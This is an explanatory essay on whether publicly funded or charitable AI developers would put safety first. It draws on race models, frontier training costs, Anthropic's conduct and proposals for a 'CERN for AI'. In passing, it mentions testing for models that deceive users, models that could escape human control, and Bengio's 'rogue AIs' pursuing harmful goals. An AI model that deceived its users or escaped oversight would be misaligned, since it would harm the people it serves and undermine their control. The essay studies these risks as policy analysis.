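# Would Public-Interest AI Developers Without Revenue Pressure Put Safety First?

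## What a public-interest AI developer is and what is claimed for it

A public-interest AI developer is an organisation that builds AI models with public or charitable money and has no owners expecting profit. Its supporters claim that it would put safety first because, without customers to win or investors to repay, it could test a model for longer, postpone or cancel its release, and spend more on finding out what might go wrong. This claim appears in arguments for an international laboratory (a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory), for publicly funded models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and for public ownership of today's leading companies.

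These models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14 open projects, describes the two stages in which developers set those numbers. Pre-training, the more expensive stage, gives the model its general command of language and facts. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

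A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model is usually ordinary today. Few organisations can build one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, named five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, all of which belong to companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

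### What a frontier model costs

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the model the public uses. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic had just reported that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for the cost of training, which multiplies the chip-hours needed by the hourly rent. They assume a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second that runs at 15% to 35% of that speed during pre-training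 and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take between 80 and 190 million chip-hours and cost between $120 million and $560 million. Some kinds of post-training use the chips less efficiently, which would raise the cost.

The final run is only a small part of the expense, though. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, final runs took 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, since it can see what worked. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's don't, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few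 to settle it. Developers also have to pay research staff, who accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing individual models in Epoch AI's 2024 breakdown.

Spending has since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. It puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Much of that capacity serves paying customers, so a developer without customers would need less.

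### Revenue pressure

Somebody has to provide this money before the model earns any. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, a gap that only investors could fill. By the autumn of 2026 the company was making a profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. It also counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, roughly twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate. A company with commitments that large has to keep growing even when it makes a profit.

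Revenue pressure is the need to win customers or investors quickly enough to pay for the next model. A founder who cared nothing for money would feel it just as much, and so would a charity that had to sell access to its models to cover its computing bills. An organisation without profit-seeking owners can therefore still be under revenue pressure, and the safety argument depends on the absence of that pressure.

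### What safety effort consists of

Safety effort is the time and computing power a developer spends, and the releases it forgoes, to find and reduce the harm a model could do. These harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of such risks depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

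Testing before release is the most familiar part of safety work. Staff and outside experts try to make the model help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, look for signs that it deceives its users, fix the problems they find and test again. This takes specialists and computing power, and every extra round delays the release while competitors sell their products.

Delay can also be a deliberate policy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models, based on measurements such as how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf, with reservations about the measurement. A company that stopped at such a limit would keep paying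 for its staff and data centres while its best product became dated.

Withholding a model costs even more, because the developer has already paid to build it. Anthropic temporarily withheld Claude Mythos, which it considered too powerful for immediate public release, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government control of AI.

The last item is protecting the weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a trained model, unlike the chips that produced it, is easy to copy and share. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model anywhere and train the safeguards out of it. To prevent this, the developer has to hire security staff and limit which of its own researchers can access the files, which slows ordinary work.

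*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models how a developer divides computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Any addition to safety research has to come out of one of the other two. Taking it from customers gives them worse service now and leaves new capabilities on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time to learn. In the model's main case, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out less worried. Gan chose the starting probabilities and much else in the model, so the results illustrate a trade-off and do not measure any real danger. A public-interest developer might differ from a commercial one because, if it has no paying customers, it can take computing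 power away from its users without losing income.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's own estimate for one week, and it leaves out anything the company gave up by waiting. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together.

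### Open-weight and fully open models

Many public-interest developers give their models away, which changes the kinds of safety effort they can make. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, code and methods. Neither term implies public funding, since Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that wide use makes the company's models better.

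A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them, so guarding them makes no sense and its safety work has to come before release. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that some of the most important safety decisions come even earlier, when developers choose the training data. They also see an advantage in full openness, because without the training data and post-training methods, outside researchers can only observe what the model does and can't verify the developer's safety claims.

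### Who counts as a public-interest developer

The argument covers organisations of five kinds, which differ in who pays and who gives the orders:

- **A government laboratory**, which the state funds and controls. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national computing laboratory, trained a family of multilingual models called Salamandra.
- **An intergovernmental laboratory**, which several states pay for jointly. The "CERN for AI" proposals belong here, and Sastry and colleagues listed a joint "AI megaproject" among the policy options in 2024.
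- **A university consortium**, such as the two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre that together built Apertus.
- **A charity**, such as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trained its own open models and has used an American government supercomputer.
- **A company taken into public ownership.** Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes running those companies' research along the lines of the US national laboratories.

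Some projects don't fit a single category. BigScience, which produced the BLOOM model, had over 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations and subsidised use of a French state supercomputer, but a private company, Hugging Face, coordinated it.

The definition excludes two kinds of organisation that people often mention alongside public-interest developers. The first is a company with a public mission in its charter. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit, but it has shareholders who expect a return. The second is a company that the public only partly owns. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes, would place half the stock of the biggest AI firms in a public wealth fund. Private investors would keep the other half,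 and the firms would still compete for customers.

### The argument in five premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out in full. Spelled out, it needs five claims.

1. **Competition for revenue makes developers less careful.** A laboratory that fears losing customers to a faster rival tests less, releases sooner or refuses to stop. Supporters can cite Anthropic's position, which Tom's Hardware reports, that it would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.
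2. **Public or charitable money removes that pressure.** The money has to be large and steady enough that the developer needn't top it up by selling services or courting investors.
3. **No equally strong pressure takes its place.** Ministers want results before elections, governments want to beat other governments, and scientists want to publish first. The premise allows for all of this and says only that it adds up to less than the pressure of the market.
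4. **The freed time and money goes to safety.** A developer could just as well spend it on covering more languages or on cheaper access. There also has to be something to spend: Tan and colleagues, who favour public AI, warn that underfunded organisations can't reliably keep up safety work.
5. **The developer is near enough to the frontier, or influential enough, to change how the most capable systems are built.** It might build such a system itself, or it might work out methods that the companies then adopt.

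If the first premise is false, commercial developers are already about as careful as they would be without competition, so removing competition gains nothing. If the second or third is false, the public developer is also in a hurry, whether for money or for some other reason. If the fourth is false, it has time to spare but uses it for something other than safety. These four premises concern only the developer's own conduct, and they could all be true of a small laboratory whose models were never dangerous. The fifth connects that conduct to the systems people worry about. If it is false, the companies at the frontier carry on as before, even if the public developer is careful.

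Each premise can also be partly true, and doubts about them add up. Someone who thought each of the five was 80% likely, and independent of the others, should give all five together about a one in three chance. The premises probably aren't independent. A government that pays enough to put a laboratory at the frontier may well want something in return, in which case the second and fifth premises would make the third less likely. The fourth and fifth are also hard to satisfy together, because a developer that uses its freedom to wait will tend to fall behind the frontier. From there it can affect the most capable systems only indirectly, through methods that others copy, staff who move to the companies, or evidence that regulators can use.

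## How competition for revenue could make a developer less careful

A developer that spends three more months testing a model pays for the whole delay, while most of the people the testing protects are outside the company and will never know about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. A monopolist would have this problem too, but competition makes it worse, because a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Every company in a market might prefer that all of them test for longer, yet each might refuse to do so alone.

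### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is its speed if it takes no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The safety level is the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 runs a 30% risk. Safety slows a team down, which makes its score *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the risk.

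If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. At *e* = 1, a rival winning safely is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's skill, where the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a lead Δ. Suppose the leader picks some safety level *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

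- **Stay behind.** The leader wins, and the follower expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
- **Overtake.** To make up the gap, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and expects just under *s* − Δ.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader that picks a safety level above Δ/*e* therefore tempts the follower to overtake. The leader will then cut its own safety to get back in front, since it can always win with a safety level that is higher than the follower's by Δ. The two keep undercutting each other until the leader is down to Δ/*e*, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. Safety can't go above 1, so the leader ends up at

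*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), or the lead divided by the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The follower expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it stays behind and just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it stays put. Had the leader tried 0.6, the follower would have expected 0.36 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking. Other values work the same way:

| Leader's safety level | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
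|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lead of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Two teams that hate to lose and are nearly level run a high risk of disaster, even though both would be better off if they slowed down together. At a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

More teams raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At half that enmity, the risks are 42% and 67%. A public laboratory that joined the race and was as keen to win as the rest would therefore raise the risk.

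### Where money comes in

In the formula, the leader's safety depends on its lead and the enmity between teams. Revenue is not a variable, and it matters only as one reason a team might mind losing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. If the companies pledged half the prize, and cared as much about the good causes as about winning it themselves, enmity would halve. A leader with a lead of 0.2 over a rival with an enmity of 0.4 could then raise its safety level from 0.5 to 1. This result is about the best theoretical support for the first premise, since it shows that safety can rise when there is less money to win.

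But the pledge only reduces the enmity that comes from money. A scientist may want to be first for the credit, and a government may fear what another government would do with the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival state. A public team that badly wants to win has a high *e* and behaves as a company with the same *e* would.

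Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's. Suppose a public laboratory that doesn't mind losing is 0.2 ahead of a company with an enmity of 1. The laboratory still chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the company would overtake it at any higher level. If the two swap places, the company can choose full safety, because the laboratory has no reason to cut safety to overtake it. In the model, replacing the follower with a public laboratory improves safety more than replacing the leader does. If several companies are close behind the leader, replacing one of them does little.

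*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of the haste at AI laboratories comes from competition for money. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Gan estimates that three competing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, and that a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. Removing only the contest for the commercial prize closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%. Laboratories also hurry because each ignores the danger it creates for the others, and the results depend on which cause of haste Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively.

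Those percentages depend on an estimate of the strength of commercial competition, which Gan gets by subtraction rather than measurement. The model assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. At that pace, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, but impatience and disregard for other laboratories could explain refusing a month's delay that lowered it by only 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for a commercial prize, though it would also include any other motive for hurrying, such as prestige or national rivalry. The exercise does suggest that laboratories going this fast must want very badly to arrive first, for whatever reason.

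In other models, whether competition for revenue makes developers less careful depends on circumstances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government forcing them to. The firms can change speed at any time, and whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back because neither wants to lose its business. In between, either can happen. Firms that care more about future profits hold back more readily. This seems to me the clearest way revenue pressure could do harm, because a company that has to satisfy its investors next quarter can't give much weight to profits ten years away.

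The two models have opposite implications for openness. In the race model, the danger is lowest when nobody knows how far along anyone is, because each team chooses once and knowing that a rival is close behind only frightens it into taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, and secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

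There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. In each round a player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and more immediate pay. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players facing a 90% maximum would behave more safely than those facing 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. Looking again at the data, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead.

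That fits the race model, but the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Every player had a competitor, so the experiment didn't measure how much more careful people are without one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the leading companies began as attempts to avoid this kind of race. Schneier and Sanders, who propose nationalising both in an essay on Schneier on Security, write that the companies' founders feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and that market incentives then "co-opted" each in turn.

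OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the common good. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that it became a public benefit corporation in 2025, still technically controlled by a non-profit, and filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. By then it was worth $852 billion and was losing money because of its computing costs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called a public offering the "most likely path", given the company's size and need for capital. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion, but a jury found that he had filed too late, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

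OpenAI says it needed more money than a charity could raise, and the costs in the previous section make that easy to believe. Its history is good evidence that charitable money alone didn't keep a frontier developer free of revenue pressure, which is a problem for the second premise. It is weaker evidence for the first premise, that revenue pressure makes developers less careful. To show that the pressure made OpenAI less careful, we would have to compare its safety effort with that of an OpenAI that had stayed a charity. If that charity had run out of money, it would have had no frontier model to compare.

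Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It was a company from the start, though its charter includes a public mission. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.34 billion, the largest such sale ever, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, roughly thirteen times that of the same months of 2025.

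Anthropic does not seem to have been short of money. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Xinhua reports a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to an accounting rule under which the book value of notes Anthropic had issued to investors rose with the company's value. The founders also hold a special share that should let them run the company indefinitely. A company in that position doesn't have to rush out a product to pay next month's bills, and its new shareholders can't easily force it to.

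Mowshowitz takes the core of Anthropic's business plan to be AI that does the work of building better AI. He reports that Anthropic tells investors, in a legal document, that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Many safety researchers regard building such AI as one of the most dangerous things a laboratory could do, and Anthropic is saying that competition obliges it to.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on what safeguards its models need. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, accused the company of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic says it would pause only if its close rivals verifiably did too. Its chief executive has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman,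 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

The race model gives this position some support, because a leader's pursuers limit how careful it can be. Gan's results support it less. When one laboratory alone adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals also slow down, though not all the way to that pace. Restraint by one company therefore achieves something, but much less than a common rule would, and dropping the commitment gave up that benefit.

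On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signers include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and several Fields medallists. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Some signers run AI businesses of their own, and others want AI built as fast as possible, so the list isn't an expert finding about Anthropic's safety work. The dropped commitment and the business plan behind the accusation matter more than the number of signers.

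The critics also describe a fault other than greed. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warning about a company that has persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. A team that believes this minds very much if another team wins, so its enmity is high for reasons unrelated to profit. The staff of a public laboratory could easily believe the same about themselves.

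### The commercial case for caution

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, and the race model leaves most of them out. For instance, an AI model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't deceive its users is both safer and easier to sell, but the race model assumes that safety always slows a developer down.

Customers can also punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. A developer that ignores safety may be found out, and then it sells nothing. If skipping precautions made a developer one and a half times as fast, it would take 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first, skipping them would be more profitable only if the chance of being found out were below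 one in six.

Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies AI to competing firms, all of which can invest in safety. The firms generally invest more when they compete on safety than when they coordinate to maximise the industry's profits. But fierce competition also reduces the profits that pay for the investment, which limits the effect.

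Customer pressure works best against harms that customers notice and can blame on the right company, such as a model that leaks their files. It works badly against the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon. The victims probably wouldn't be customers, and if no model has yet caused such a harm, buyers have no record to judge by.

Liability is similarly limited. The prospect of damages should make a company careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, further damages add no deterrent. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about risks to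 everyone else. That is roughly what one would expect from a document written for shareholders, and it shows the limits of relying on shareholders to keep a company careful.

Caution can also lose a company money. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said that all federal agencies had been told to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far, and Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute to put off some customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned investors more broadly that its views on safety could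 bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation.

So a company under heavy revenue pressure gave up a large customer over a limit it thought important. That refutes the crude version of the first premise, that companies always take the money, but not the more careful version, that they take fewer precautions than they would without competitors. The refusal concerned who could use a model and for what, and a company can be strict about that while still hurrying to build the next one.

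### What the Mythos decision can show

The best-known case of restraint is Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to hold back its model Claude Mythos as too powerful and give access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought that some might release them without similar safeguards.

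Supporters of commercial development can fairly point out that Anthropic held back a product people would have paid for, in the year it was preparing to sell its shares. Yet a purely commercial company might have done the same. Operators of power grids and hospitals are valuable customers, and saying that a model is too powerful to release is good advertising for it. A public release that led to a wave of cyberattacks could also have brought lawsuits and wrecked the share sale. Sincere worry and self-interest can both explain the decision, so it doesn't show which one was behind it.

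Restraint that nobody heard about would be better evidence of motive, because the developer gains no publicity from it, but outsiders can't count it. Restraint that continued after a rival released an equally capable model would also be better evidence, but it would be odd to expect. Once a comparable model is freely available, withholding one's own protects almost nobody, so even a developer with the best intentions might as well release it.

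The first premise depends less on the motive for restraint than on how long the restraint could last. Anthropic's forecast implies that within a year its rivals would catch up and waiting would do much less good, however worried the company was. A public developer in the same position would lose no sales by waiting longer, but it would have the same rivals. To find out whether freedom from sales pressure makes a difference, researchers would need to compare many developers with similar models and different owners, as they have done with nuclear plants and hospitals, but the few developers at the frontier of AI are all companies.

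## The case for a joint public laboratory, or "CERN for AI"

No public body has yet built a frontier model, so the case for a joint public laboratory rests on proposed designs. Most of these borrow their name from CERN, which twelve European countries set up in 1954 because none of them could match American or Soviet science alone. Gary Marcus, an American scientist, first suggested a "CERN for AI" in public at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the city. Since then, people have used the phrase for so many purposes that it doesn't make clear what the speaker wants to build.

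### Four projects under one name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is the source for this count, which appears in a reply that the post's author wrote with the AI model Claude, so it deserves some caution. According to that reply, people use the label for four things:

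- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories
- an international institute that tests models for safety
- a way for Europe to get enough computing power to compete
- a joint project to build frontier models, which in its strongest form would merge the leading developers

These proposals would affect safety in different ways. A testing institute might never train a large model, while a merged project would train the largest in the world. Darryl Wright compared such proposals in 2023 for an AI governance course, and complained that it was often unclear whether the proposals aimed to make AI safer or more capable.

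### No profit to earn, or no rival close behind

Supporters usually expect a joint laboratory to be more patient than a company because it would not need to make a profit and would have no rival close enough to overtake it. They tend to treat these as a single reason, but a laboratory could easily have one advantage without the other.

In the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. A laboratory that doesn't mind losing therefore still has to cut safety when a hostile rival is close behind, while a company with a long enough lead can maintain full safety even if its owners are greedy.

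So a developer can have no close rival without public money, but public money might still affect what it does with its lead. In the model, a team can use its lead only for safety, whereas a real company could use it to launch more products or get even further ahead. The company would also still bear only part of the harm from any disaster. A large lead lets a developer go slowly, and one without shareholders may be more willing to do so.

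Removing the profit motive could also be enough to protect safety without a lead, but only if it were removed for every serious competitor. If no team minds losing, enmity is zero and no team has a reason to cut safety.

### One project far ahead of the rest

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (late 2024), Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, set out a detailed plan for a merger. He wants a small group of companies and countries to start a civilian project that others would join until it led the world. The stages would overlap, but most of the early effort would go into security and safety, before the members tried to make models much more capable.

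Security comes first because thieves, some of them reckless, would otherwise take whatever the project invented. According to Brundage, no AI data centre today is both large and secure. The members would press chipmakers for better protection, since the protected part of a current chip can't hold a full-size model, and would then build large, secure data centres. They would also try to divide up knowledge of training methods so that one leaker couldn't reveal everything, and might ask an agency such as the US National Security Agency to attack the defences regularly. This stage would succeed when removing a model's weights required a visible series of decisions involving many people.

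The next stage is safety research. Companies would test one another's models, which they seldom do now, and outside scientists could study the inner workings of the best models without anyone publishing the weights. The members would agree on one set of rules for when to build more capable models. The public would have a say in how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability.

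Only then would the members pool their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human ability, stopping for tests along the way. Brundage calls this the most dangerous stage. Progress would probably speed up, because no company today has most of the relevant computing power and each seems to know methods the others don't. A merger would therefore give the project more time but also let it advance faster, so a lot would depend on whether the members chose to wait. Finally, the members would share the benefits, mostly through weaker versions of the models and remote access to the strongest.

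Brundage wants to centralise the technology but not the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help write the rules for how the AI behaves, and the most important decisions would need approval from more people. Randomly chosen citizens would make some of these decisions, partly because a member with a secret AI project might otherwise use its vote to slow the others down while it caught up. The United States would ideally lead at first, alongside its close allies and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. China would have to join soon after.

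The plan should make AI safer in two ways. The best safety and security engineers, who now each help only one company, would work together. And a project far ahead of everyone else could take its time, because smaller projects couldn't win "even if they completely disregarded safety." In the race model, this corresponds to a lead of 1, the only lead that allows full safety against a follower with the highest possible enmity.

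Brundage addresses the profit motive in a separate argument. He thinks that because dangerous AI puts everyone at risk, neither a company deciding on the basis of profit nor a government pursuing its national interest should develop it alone. That is mainly a claim about who has the right to decide. The prediction that the project would be careful depends on the size of its lead, and Brundage concedes that the project could slow down only as long as outsiders' abilities allowed.

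### A monopoly by treaty

Brundage's project would have to move faster than its rivals, whereas Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that would outlaw such rivals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. The treaty would make one highly secure facility the only place in the world allowed to train advanced models. They suggest limiting everybody else to 10^24 operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell within 10^26, a hundred times that limit.

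Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would have to refuse larger jobs. Member states would also stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

Researchers at the facility would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models, and if not, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. No frontier company follows a rule this strict, and Hausenloy and colleagues explain why a company would struggle to adopt it. Safer designs are likely to be less capable for the same computing power, so buyers would choose unsafe ones as long as somebody was selling them. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and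 also cites competition, arguing that a worldwide cap on computing power would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

In the race model, this approach widens the lead by holding the followers back, without making the leader faster. It works only as long as the cap does, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that developers are learning to do more with less computing power, so they would lower the limit over time. They also see a danger in the research itself, because a leaked method for getting more ability out of a small model could make a large one much more powerful. A single laboratory might explore too few ideas, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

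They cover how to enforce the ban in much more detail than who would decide whether a model had passed, and they don't address whether countries would sign. Other designs for a single laboratory are less strict. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published one that would put frontier training in a shared facility and let only countries that accepted verifiable safety commitments build up large amounts of computing power. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two leading powers should back one laboratory together because racing has serious downsides for both.

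### Several laboratories that answer to no single government

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's models, worries that a single project would also be a single point of failure. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but not run by them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power.

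The laboratories would build AI that could defend people against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. They would share discoveries with each other but keep many secret from others, because attackers could use published defences to work out how to evade them.

Bengio gives separate reasons for not letting private owners or government ministers control the laboratories. Investors would push a company to raise its revenue and market share, which would lead it to hide discoveries that the other laboratories needed and to favour riskier products. For instance, an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. A government might want the technology for military or economic dominance, or for use against its political opponents. The democracies would therefore negotiate the funding together, and the rules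 would forbid the laboratories to use AI to achieve such dominance.

More than the other proposals, this one is built on the premise that no equally strong pressure would replace the pressure for revenue. It depends more on the laboratories' motives than on one of them having a lead, because several laboratories sharing their results would stay roughly level. In the race model, that would be safe if none of them minded another finishing first. But Bengio wants a little competition between them, because he thinks it speeds up research.

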